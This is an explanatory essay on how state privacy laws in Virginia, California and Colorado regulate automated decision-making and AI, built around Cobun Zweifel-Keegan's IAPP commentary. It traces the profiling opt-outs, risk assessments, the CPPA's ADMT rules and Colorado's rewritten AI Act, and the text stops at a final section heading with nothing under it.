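# Cobun Zweifel-Keegan on state privacy laws as a basis for AI rules

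## What state privacy laws already say about AI

A comprehensive state privacy law gives consumers rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them, across most sectors. California passed the first in 2018, and almost half the states now have one. Legislators wrote these laws to be technology-neutral, but several provisions apply to software that scores people or predicts their behavior, and much of that software is now artificial intelligence (AI). This section examines the claim that state privacy laws therefore already contain working rules for AI, whether or not a state has passed a law specifically about AI.

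Cobun Zweifel-Keegan has repeatedly made parts of this claim since 2023. He is the Washington, D.C., managing director of the IAPP, a membership organization for privacy professionals, and writes its column "A view from DC". He was previously deputy director of privacy initiatives at BBB National Programs, where he advised independent bodies that hold companies to voluntary but enforceable privacy commitments, according to his IAPP profile. An editor's note above his November 2025 column describes the IAPP as "policy neutral", and the column is labeled "opinion", so the judgments in it are his and not the organization's.

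Zweifel-Keegan's position is spread across columns and co-written analyses, many of them prompted by that week's news. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) comes closest to stating the claim outright. Early in the year, they noted that many comprehensive privacy laws already let people refuse, or at least question, automated decisions with legal weight, and that most new privacy bills do the same. In their spring 2026 slides, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, Rice and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) listed new automated-decision rules in the privacy laws of California and Connecticut among the major AI laws of 2025.

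Others have made stronger claims. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024) wrote that state privacy laws "play a crucial role in shaping the use of AI technologies". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), called restrictions on profiling a "de facto AI enforcement mechanism", but it was predicting how state attorneys general would use their existing powers rather than counting cases.

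### Three tools in one statute

Counts of these laws differ slightly. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that wants a single national standard, counted 23 in November 2026, after Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined during the year. That matches the IAPP's count, since Fazlioglu (2025), in *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*, found 19 as of July 2025, before those four joined. Salow (2026), in *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States*, counted 24 by June. The extra state is probably Florida. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, leaves Florida out because most of its law binds only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that also run a large advertising business, a smart speaker service or a big app store.

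None of the four new laws is in force yet. Oklahoma's and Louisiana's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Alabama's on May 1, 2027, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Vermont's follows in 2028.

Zweifel-Keegan does not expect Congress to replace state privacy laws soon. In September 2026 he told Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that the chance of a comprehensive federal law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". In the November 2025 column of *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2025) had already concluded that the patchwork of state laws would last in some form, and warned that "small differences can have major compliance impacts".

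Still, Francis found that as of December 2025, all of the laws except California's were built on the same template, the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never passed. Virginia was the first to enact a version, and its statute is short enough to show how the parts work. Suppose a national apartment company runs Virginians' rental applications through a model that predicts who will pay on time.

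The first tool is the profiling opt-out. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal data rights; consumers* section, an applicant may refuse "profiling in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects" on him or her. The Code of Virginia's *Definitions* section makes profiling "any form of automated processing performed on personal data to evaluate, analyze, or predict" such things as a person's economic situation, health, reliability or behavior. The decisions that count are those by which a company provides or denies:

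- financial and lending services, housing or insurance
- education enrollment or employment opportunities
- health care services or basic necessities such as food and water
- criminal justice.

The apartment company's model meets both definitions. It predicts reliability, and whether someone gets a home depends on the prediction. The definitions apply whether the model is a neural network or a simple points table, so a law that never mentions AI can cover it.

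The company has 45 days to respond to the request and can extend that once by another 45. If it refuses, the applicant can appeal to the company, which must reply in writing within 60 days and give its reasons. By then, someone else has probably rented the apartment. The section also leaves open who decides after an applicant opts out, because it doesn't require the company to replace the model with a person. The Code of Virginia's *Data controller responsibilities; transparency* section requires companies to clearly and conspicuously disclose the right to opt out of data sales and targeted advertising, but applicants must rely on the general privacy notice to learn that they can opt out of profiling. The company may not turn people away for opting out, although the same section permits it to offer them a different price or quality of service.

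Workers have less protection. Virginia's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context", so employees cannot opt out when their employer scores them with software, even though the list of significant decisions includes employment opportunities. California is the exception because its law covers employees' data. Many state laws also exempt whole organizations that federal privacy statutes already regulate, including financial institutions and health care providers. As a result, many lenders and hospitals are exempt even though lending and health care are on nearly every state's list.

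States also differ on how automated a decision must be to trigger the right. Connecticut used to limit its opt-out to "solely automated" decisions. Francis points out that this phrase is ambiguous, which may affect whether companies put a human in the loop. On one reading, the whole process would fall outside the law if an employee glanced at each score before approving it. Since July 1, 2026, Connecticut's right has covered any automated decision with the required effects. Minnesota added a separate right to question a profiling decision and learn the reasons for it, which IAPP's *Peering through the US state privacy law kaleidoscope* (2025) called novel.

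The second tool, the data protection assessment, is required even if no consumer acts. The Code of Virginia's *Data protection assessments* section requires a company to conduct and document one for targeted advertising, data sales, any use of sensitive data, any other processing with a heightened risk of harm, and profiling with a "reasonably foreseeable risk" of certain injuries. Those injuries include unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial or reputational harm, and offensive intrusion into private affairs. A rent-payment model trained on past tenants could easily carry a risk of disparate impact, so the apartment company would have to document the model's benefits and weigh them against the risks to applicants, taking into account any safeguards that reduce those risks.

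This is close to what people in AI governance call an impact assessment. Its weakness is that the company assesses itself, and no outsider has to review the result. The Attorney General can demand the document during an investigation, but it is otherwise confidential. The section also does not forbid a company from going ahead when the risks outweigh the benefits. From January 1, 2027, Delaware will require companies above certain volume thresholds to carry out an impact assessment for profiling that feeds automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. California calls the document a risk assessment and has written separate regulations on automated decision-making technology.

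The third set of rules covers sensitive data. In Virginia, a company may not process such data without consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous". Sensitive data includes data revealing race or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, a health diagnosis, sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status, along with children's data, precise location, and genetic or biometric data used to identify someone. The apartment company would therefore need consent before using a diagnosis in its model. In California, a business can start using most sensitive data without consent, but the consumer can then tell it to limit that use to what is needed for the service or for certain permitted business purposes.

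What these laws cover depends largely on their definitions. Virginia's definition of biometric data leaves out photographs, video and audio recordings, and "data generated therefrom", so its wording seems to exclude a faceprint that software extracts from a picture. Zweifel-Keegan has proposed a "gossip test" for deciding what should count as sensitive.

### From privacy laws into AI bills

Francis traces the phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. State legislators later took it from there for the profiling opt-out, and in recent years sponsors of AI bills have borrowed it to define the "consequential decisions" their bills would govern. Colorado's AI law is the best-known attempt to regulate such decisions.

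In a November 2023 column for the IAPP on how the law should define AI, Zweifel-Keegan quoted an early federal example from a bill on AI accountability and transparency. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the bill that week. One of its categories, the "high-impact AI system", covered systems developed specifically to make decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance.

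All six of those fields are also on Virginia's list, but the bill was narrower. It left out criminal justice and basic necessities, and it covered only systems that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. Its definition also depended on the purpose for which a developer had built the system, while Virginia's depends on what a company does with personal data. A lender that used a general-purpose chatbot to screen borrowers might have fallen outside the bill's definition, because nobody had built the chatbot for lending. The same use would count as profiling under Virginia's definition, unless the lender was exempt.

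In that column, Zweifel-Keegan noted a resemblance to a draft memo from the White House budget office, which had sorted the government's own AI systems into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" ones. He took the overlap as a possible sign that ideas about AI risk were converging, but he did not make the connection to privacy law. Francis traced the longer lineage through state privacy laws and back to Europe, which better supports the claim that AI legislation builds on privacy law.

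By 2026, state AI bills were borrowing rights as well as definitions from privacy laws. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted twelve bills in at least eight states that would let people appeal an automated decision, and observed that such rights were no longer only a matter for privacy law. The appeal in most of these bills goes well beyond the one in Virginia's privacy law, which lets people appeal a company's refusal to honor an opt-out request. The AI bills would let a person turned down by an automated system submit documents to a human reviewer, who would have to explain the reasoning and could overturn the result. No bill with this broader right had passed when they wrote.

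### Sorting AI systems by risk

The Thune-Klobuchar bill was one example in Zweifel-Keegan's column about the difficulty of defining AI. He wrote that people in policy debates used "AI" for everything from a future singularity to the sort function in a spreadsheet. He examined the federal definition that President Biden's executive order on AI had just adopted, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. He asked whether it would cover a system that set its own objectives, or one that perceived only a virtual environment. Despite these uncertain cases, the definition was broad, and lawmakers who use a broad definition must then distinguish among the systems it covers.

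According to Zweifel-Keegan, it had become clear to policymakers that AI requirements "must differentiate between high-risk and low ...". He wrote that safeguards should vary with the level of risk. Risk assessments would be a best practice for many AI systems, and the law would require stronger measures, such as accountability to a third party, only for those with the highest risks.

In both points, Zweifel-Keegan seems to be describing where policy was heading more than demanding it. He offered no cutoff of his own and called designating high-risk systems "fraught". He noted that the drafters of the EU's AI Act had left generative AI off their high-risk list until public alarm peaked in 2023, and then made the controversial decision to add it.

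State privacy laws already do some of this sorting. The opt-out applies only to decisions with serious effects, and the assessment applies to a wider set of risky uses, much as Zweifel-Keegan thought risk assessments should. Virginia's statute has no equivalent of the third-party check.

Privacy legislation can impose heavier duties than Virginia's law does. In *A View from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in June 2023 that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill from 2022, would have required algorithmic impact assessments and evaluations of algorithm design. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have enforced both requirements. He thought the next version of the bill would probably keep an active role for privacy rules on AI, but Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

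Outside auditors appear instead in bills on frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan pointed to proposals in Illinois and Michigan that would require developers to hire a third party to check whether they follow their own safety or security plans. Other AI bills tend to recommend such assessments without requiring them. The two writers attributed the difference to the severity of the possible harms, which for frontier models include weapons of mass destruction. A model that decides who gets an apartment poses much less severe risks, and in Virginia only its owner has to assess it.

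## California's rules on automated decisions

In 2020, California voters amended the state's privacy law and told a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), to write regulations that let people opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and get information about its use. The statute does not define ADMT or mention it anywhere else. In his column of November 20, 2026, Zweifel-Keegan called this "essentially a placeholder" and wrote that the finished regulations give it "real substance". Companies must comply with the ADMT rules by January 1, 2027.

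The agency released its first draft on November 27, 2023. Zweifel-Keegan analyzed it for the IAPP before the agency's board discussed it on December 8. He expected California to add to a growing number of privacy laws that govern AI when companies use it for profiling and decisions. He noted that the draft was early and could change. The agency later cut it back considerably.

### The first draft

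Suppose someone applies online for a job at a large California retailer. Software scores her application, and a recruiter looks at the scores before choosing whom to interview.

Under the CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), the retailer would have been using ADMT even though a person made the choice. The definition covered any system, software or process that used personal information and computation to make or execute a decision "or facilitate human decisionmaking". In *CPPA releases initial automated decision-making rules proposal*, Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Andrews that the definition could "sweep up common-place technology like calculators and spreadsheets".

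Zweifel-Keegan counted six possible situations in which a company would owe people a notice, access to information and an opt-out:

- decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- profiling of employees, contractors, job applicants or students
- profiling in publicly accessible places, such as stores and stadiums
- profiling for behavioral advertising
- profiling of children under 16
- use of personal data to train ADMT.

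The agency had marked the last three for its board to discuss, which he thought might be a sign of disagreements to come. He singled out training because people would have been able to keep their data out of some AI systems, which could have widely affected the debate over AI training.

The retailer's software met two of the conditions because it contributed to an employment decision and profiled a job applicant. Profiling alone was enough, so the applicant would have had the same rights even if the recruiter had ignored the score.

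Before scoring her, the retailer would have had to send a "pre-use notice" explaining why it used the software and how to opt out. The notice would have linked to more detail, including the software's logic, the factors that most affected the score, and whether anyone had evaluated the software for validity, reliability and fairness. Afterward she could have asked what her score was, how the retailer had used it, and how the logic applied to her. If the retailer turned her down, it would have had to tell her about these rights without being asked, and explain how to complain to the agency and the attorney general.

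If the applicant opted out before scoring began, the retailer could not score her. If she opted out later, it had to stop within 15 business days (Zweifel-Keegan gives this as 15 days) and tell its vendors to stop too. It also could no longer use or keep the information the software had already processed. The draft did not explicitly require the retailer to reconsider an applicant it had already rejected.

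The draft made exceptions for security, fraud prevention and physical safety, and for providing a good or service that the consumer had specifically requested. A company using the last exception had to show that it had no reasonable alternative to the software. The draft presumed that an alternative existed if others in the industry had managed without such software. The company could rebut this by showing that the alternative would be futile, less fair or accurate, or extremely burdensome. One example in the draft was a job-matching service that had to screen thousands of résumés for a job starting the same day.

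Zweifel-Keegan compared the draft with Colorado's privacy regulations and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Like the draft, Colorado's regulations covered software that assists people, which they called "human involved automated processing". But Colorado allowed some additional exceptions to the opt-out when a human was involved, while California's draft applied the same exceptions whatever the human's role. The GDPR is stricter because it prohibits "fully" automated decisions unless the company has a legal basis, but it covers fewer systems. In Europe, the retailer could argue that its decision was not fully automated because a recruiter was involved.

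He concluded that the wider scope of some US state laws would keep challenging the privacy professionals who carry out opt-outs, even though those laws may demand less of each system. In the job application example, the retailer would have needed a way to exclude one application from the scoring and still have the recruiter judge it fairly against hundreds of scored ones.

Other lawyers disagreed about whether the draft's scope was unusual. Byte Back's blog post *CPPA Publishes Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology AI Regulations* (2023) called the draft "much broader" than Colorado's rules. Lothar Determann of the law firm Baker McKenzie told Andrews that it was "excessive", while Dominique Shelton Leipzig of Mayer Brown thought it was in line with the GDPR and proposals in other countries. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison suggests that the draft went further than the GDPR, at least on human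 involvement.

### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The CPPA began formal rulemaking in November 2024 with a somewhat narrower definition, which covered technology that executed a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially" facilitated it. An article in the National Law Review explained that software met the last condition if its output was a key factor in a person's decision. The retailer's score would probably still have qualified.

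Business groups wanted more cuts. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, objected, among other things, that the proposal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Governor Gavin Newsom also gave feedback, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The agency published a revised text in May 2025, and its board adopted the rules unanimously on July 24. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on September 22, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

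In the final text, CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), software is ADMT only if it replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. That means the company uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A human reviewer counts only if he or she:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyzes it along with any other relevant information
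- has the authority to make or change the decision.

An employee who approved each score at a glance would fail this test. California therefore avoids the ambiguity in Connecticut's former "solely automated" wording. The rules also explicitly exclude calculators and spreadsheets unless they replace human decision-making. This exclusion largely addresses Lamont's concern.

The CPPA explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use of the technology "at this time", simplify compliance, and bring its rules closer to those of other jurisdictions. It may revisit the definition. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, objected that the opt-out now seemed to cover only decisions in which the technology fully replaced a person's judgment.

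The CPPA also removed every reference to artificial intelligence from the rules. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed, because the rules, like Virginia's privacy law, apply to any technology that meets the definition.

The 2023 draft required a risk assessment, California's name for a data protection assessment, for every use that people could opt out of. The final rules set separate triggers for opt-outs and assessments, and still require assessments for several uses that people can no longer opt out of.

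| Use of personal data | 2023 draft: notice, access and opt-out | Final rules: notice, access and opt-out | Final rules: risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on credit, housing, education, jobs or health care | Yes | Yes, if software replaces human decision-making; the opt-out has exceptions | Yes, if software replaces human decision-making |
| Decisions on insurance, criminal justice or essential goods | Yes | No | Only if another trigger applies |
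| Profiling workers, job applicants or students | Yes | No | Yes, if the company infers traits from systematic observation |
| Profiling in public places | Yes | No | Only for inferences from presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Option for discussion | No | Only if another trigger applies, such as selling or sharing data |
| Profiling children under 16 | Option for discussion | No | Yes, if the company knows the child's age |
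| Training automated systems | Option for discussion | No | Yes, for systems meant for significant decisions, and for facial or emotion recognition |

None of the three options that Zweifel-Keegan identified as possible sources of disagreement became a ground for opting out.

### The job applicant in 2027

The applicant's rights now depend on what the recruiter does. If the recruiter reads every application alongside its score and can overrule the software, the retailer is not using ADMT, so these rules do not require it to give her a pre-use notice, an opt-out or an explanation of the score.

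If the software instead rejects everyone below a cutoff and the recruiter sees only the remaining applications, the retailer appears to be using ADMT on the rejected applicants, because nobody reviewed their applications. The recruiter's careful review of the others would not change that.

Even then, she may be unable to opt out. The final rules let an employer refuse an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations' definition of performance at work excludes union membership and interest in other jobs, so a score that predicted either would probably not qualify for this exception. The retailer first judges for itself whether its software works. The CPPA deleted a requirement that risk assessments identify certain evaluations of ADMT, and the final text only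 suggests policies, procedures and training as safeguards a company may consider.

A company can also avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider whatever the applicant submits. This resembles the appeal in the 2026 AI bills that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted, except that California lets the company choose between an appeal and an opt-out. An employer that qualifies for the hiring exception doesn't have to offer either.

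The applicant keeps her right to information. The pre-use notice must describe how the software affects the decision and name any exception the employer relies on. If she asks later, the employer must explain the software's logic well enough for her to understand how it processed her data, and must tell her how the result was used. The employer may withhold trade secrets and no longer has to say whether anyone tested the system for fairness. The agency also dropped the notice that would have followed a rejection, so she has to remember the pre-use notice and ask for the explanation herself.

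In some cases, current employees have stronger rights than job applicants. An exception much like the one for hiring covers software that assigns work or sets pay, but it doesn't cover software that promotes, demotes, suspends or fires people. For those decisions, the employer must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human.

Much now depends on human involvement, so it is important that employers are honest about it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warned of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. California's three conditions guard against a person who merely rubber-stamps the result, but companies must apply them to themselves.

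The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. A California employer that makes the same mistake will not send a pre-use notice, so an applicant may not know that software scored her.

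### Whom the rules leave out

David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, has objected that most state privacy laws exempt the health and financial organizations that make the most consequential decisions. This seriously weakens the claim that privacy law already regulates important uses of AI.

California's exemptions generally cover certain kinds of data rather than whole organizations, so an exempt organization must still follow the law for its other data. Under the CPPA regulations, an insurance company must follow the privacy law for personal data that falls outside the state's insurance code. That would include data from job applicants, but not data the company collects to write a policy.

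The same division applies in health care and finance. California's law does not cover health data protected by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, so software that helps process claims under a group health plan might fall outside the rules, as the National Law Review noted. The law also exempts data covered by the main federal financial privacy statute, which includes much of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. A bank or for-profit hospital chain that uses software to screen job applicants cannot rely on these exemptions for the applicants' data. California's rules address Stauss's objection fairly well for jobs but much less well for loans and medical treatment.

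The law's definition of a business also limits who the rules cover. It excludes government bodies and many non-profits, so public universities and many private ones are exempt, even though the rules list admissions as a significant decision. In his November 2026 column, Zweifel-Keegan wrote more generally that many automated systems may fall outside the rules because of the underlying law's scope.

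Coverage of workers remains California's clearest difference from other states. Some of its rules also cover independent contractors. The rules on pay cover payment for each assignment, which should include a delivery driver's fee for a trip. The rules on assigning work cover only employees, so they don't apply to software that decides which contractor gets the trip. The agency's first audit of a whole sector concerns how ride, delivery and other gig platforms handle the data of consumers and workers, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*.

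### What a risk assessment has to show

If the retailer's software rejects applicants by itself, the retailer must also complete a risk assessment. The assessment is due before the retailer uses any system introduced since the regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, and by December 31, 2027 for an older system still in use. The retailer must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that significantly affects the risks.

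California's instructions are more detailed than Virginia's. The retailer must give a specific purpose, list the data it needs, explain the software's logic and its limitations, and describe how it will use the scores. It must consider the possible harms to applicants and set out its safeguards. Someone with a say in whether to use the software must approve the assessment. If the retailer bought the software from a company that trained it on personal data, that company must supply the facts the retailer needs.

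Under the regulations, the goal of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. Virginia's statute has no such goal. The retailer does the weighing itself, and it may consult outside experts or consumer groups but doesn't have to. By contrast, the cybersecurity audits in the same regulations must be independent.

Regulators will also see less than the instructions suggest. The agency dropped a plan to have companies submit abridged assessments. Companies will instead file the number of assessments they conducted and the kinds of data involved, and an executive will attest under penalty of perjury that the company did the work. The agency or the attorney general can require a company to submit the full "risk assessment report" within 30 days. But the regulations' definition of that report leaves out the benefits and negative impacts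 of the processing, both of which a company must identify. A company could apparently submit a complete report without showing how it compared the two, which is the central part of the assessment.

Whether assessments change what companies do is an old dispute in privacy law. In *Assessing the Assessments*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, Tobin-Miyaji (2025) examined how to make them more effective. Much of the earlier argument concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has used assessments to oversee companies' privacy programs. In *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, Hoofnagle examined two of these, on Google and TRENDnet. He argued that policymakers mistake assessments for formal audits, which lets the FTC and the companies promote them as more effective than they are.

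Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who had represented Google in an FTC investigation, told Axios in *Privacy smokescreen* (2019) that internal assessments work well because employees can lose their jobs, and companies can face prosecution, if they fail. He also thought it was impossible to formally audit dozens of products regularly.

California's perjury clause lends some support to Gidari's argument, since an executive who attests to an assessment that never took place risks prosecution. The clause does less to deter poor assessments, because the executive attests only that the company conducted an assessment and that the filing is accurate, not that the company weighed the risks well. The first filings, for assessments conducted in 2026 and 2027, are due by April 1, 2028.

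## Colorado's AI law and the federal attempt to suspend state rules

California put its rules on automated decisions inside its privacy law, whereas Colorado, which already had a privacy law, passed a separate AI statute in May 2024. The Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it a few weeks before the new date, so it never took effect.

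The act's main addition to privacy law was a duty of care. Developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them on people, would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado’s Not Finished Regulating AI*, an article by the law firm Mintz, quotes the act's definition of that term, which covered unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits. The act also required risk-management programs, impact assessments and detailed disclosures to consumers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

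Privacy law already had something like the impact assessment, but Virginia's version does not require a company to act on the findings. The duty of care would have let the attorney general ask whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

### The rewrite that failed in 2025

Governor Jared Polis signed the act reluctantly and encouraged legislators to narrow it. In April 2025, the act's original sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced SB 318, an overhaul of the act. In *Colorado considers re-forging AI guardrails*, Zweifel-Keegan described the bill as a significant scaling back. It would have removed the duty of care and the requirement to report incidents to the attorney general. It would also have defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, instead of creating a new legal test.

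He thought the bill reflected a wider shift in AI policy from managing risk to favoring innovation. The same week, California's privacy regulator announced plans to cut back its own rules.

SB 318 also borrowed an idea from privacy regulation. Deployers would have had duties only when an AI system was the "principal basis" for a decision. Zweifel-Keegan found the bill's definition of that term "reminiscent of Colorado's privacy rules" because it depended on a lack of "meaningful human involvement". Those rules sort automated decisions by how much a person contributes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, a company must honor an opt-out from profiling that is "solely automated" or "human reviewed". It may refuse an opt-out from "human involved" profiling if it gives the consumer certain information about the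 decision. Similarly, a deployer could have avoided the AI act's duties under SB 318 by giving a person a real part in the decision.

Zweifel-Keegan concluded that deployers that remained covered would have more responsibility under the bill than under the 2024 act, citing its stronger disclosures and restructured right to appeal. He also quoted Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, who had told the Colorado Sun that industry got nearly everything it wanted but that the law's foundation was "still strong". Legislators did not pass the bill by the May 7 deadline.

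### Four layers of transparency

Polis called a special session that August, partly to give legislators another chance to amend the act, but they only delayed it to June 30, 2026. In *What does AI transparency mean to lawmakers?*, Zweifel-Keegan examined the last public amendment before the talks collapsed. It would have replaced the act's more detailed division of responsibilities with joint liability for developers and deployers. Deployers would still have had to give people clear notices and a way to correct the data behind an "algorithmic decision".

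From this he concluded that transparency remains "the unspoiled core of AI governance laws" even when legislators strip out the other duties. He called the result a "notice and choice" approach, after an older style of privacy regulation where companies tell people what they do with data and let them accept or refuse. He also saw a "retreat" to this approach in other states. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut told him he doubted he could pass a broad bill on consequential decisions in 2026 and would focus on "general transparency, just a right to know".

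Zweifel-Keegan divided transparency into four layers:

- Notice of automation: a company informs people that they are dealing with an AI system, especially where they would expect a human. His examples were the chatbot rules in Utah and California.
- Disclosure of consequences: the company explains why people are seeing the notice, so that they know their rights or opportunities may be at stake. The Colorado AI Act required this for consequential decisions.
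- Transparent data provenance: people can find out when a company has used their personal data to train or run a system, and in some cases correct it, delete it or ask for a new result. He also put the labeling of AI-generated content here, citing a Virginia bill.
- Explainability: people learn which factors influenced a decision, including how the model weighted their data. His example was Connecticut's amended privacy law, which requires an explanation after an automated decision.

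The later layers give people more to act on. Someone who knows only that software scored her can do little about it. She can correct a mistake if she knows which data the software used, and dispute the result if she knows what counted against her. Zweifel-Keegan acknowledged that transparency may seem a minimal protection, and that laws against deceptive practices arguably already require it in many cases. He wrote that whether it leads to "meaningful choice and redress" depends on how legislators and companies put the layers into practice.

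### What survived in 2026

Colorado's next rewrite, SB 26-189, passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It removes the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. In their slides on the bill, Rice and Zweifel-Keegan described this as a shift to a law focused on transparency. Zweifel-Keegan's September column had given reason to expect that shift.

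The four layers are a good way to check how much transparency is left. Suppose the apartment company with the rent-payment model turns down an applicant in Denver in 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), before using the model, the company must notify her that the software will affect a consequential decision. This notice, which can be a prominent link near the online application, covers the first two layers.

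Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to request the name of the software and its developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. These details are the third layer. The company has to pass on only what it received from the developer, and it may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. She can have factual errors corrected, but not the score.

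The fourth layer is much weaker. The 2024 act would have required the company to state the principal reasons for the rejection, according to Davis Polk, but the new law requires only a description of the software's role. If the applicant asks for a human review, the reviewer must have access to the "principal factors" behind the score, but the law does not clearly require anyone to share them with the applicant. Zweifel-Keegan's phrase "unspoiled core" therefore describes the first three layers better than the fourth.

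"Notice and choice" does not quite describe the new law either, because the law gives the applicant no way to refuse the model in advance. Her remedies come after the rejection and go beyond notice. They include a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision and must not simply default to the software's output, but the company owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

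The "principal basis" test was dropped. The new law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is both more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Lawyers disagree about how this compares with the 2024 "substantial factor" test. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the bill raised the threshold, while Mintz called the change an expansion. Mintz's article joins the two conditions with "or", but the statute uses "and", so the test is narrower than the article suggests.

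Colorado's law is still much broader than California's, which doesn't cover a retailer whose recruiter properly reviews every application. Colorado's law would probably cover the same retailer if the scores affected whom the recruiter chose. The two states seemed to be converging when Zweifel-Keegan compared their drafts in May 2025, but they have since moved apart on the role of the human.

The new law also covers some decisions that privacy laws often miss, including those about employees and job applicants and those made by lenders. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal credit law already requires if those notices contain the same information. This partly answers Stauss's objection about exempt industries, but insurers and health care organizations remain largely exempt for decisions outside employment.

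### Draft rules and a lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules for the new law by January 1, 2027. Byte Back (2026) reported that his office published a first draft on August 11, covering what "materially influences" means, what companies must disclose after a rejection and what counts as meaningful human review. A revised draft followed on October 6, before a public hearing on October 26.

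Business groups asked for more time to comply and warned that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected to the revised draft's presumption that software materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a recruiter reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, but a company can rebut it by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. Putting the burden on the company makes some sense because it has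 those records and the applicant does not.

The draft would also restore some of the missing explanation. If the Denver applicant asked for her personal data, the company would have to include her final score and any inferences about her. Crenshaw wanted companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because people might use the scores to figure out how a model works. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

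A lawsuit has made it uncertain when Colorado will enforce the law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act, arguing in part that its provisions on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' output to match the state's preferred views. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) extends the pause to any replacement passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189.

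Under the order, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. So if the state adopts the rules just before the deadline, companies will probably have at least several weeks in early 2027 when the law is in effect but the state cannot act on violations. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the rewrite removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make some or all of its claims moot.

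After that, enforcement will be cautious. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's own requirements, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. He has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance.

### What Colorado's privacy law still requires

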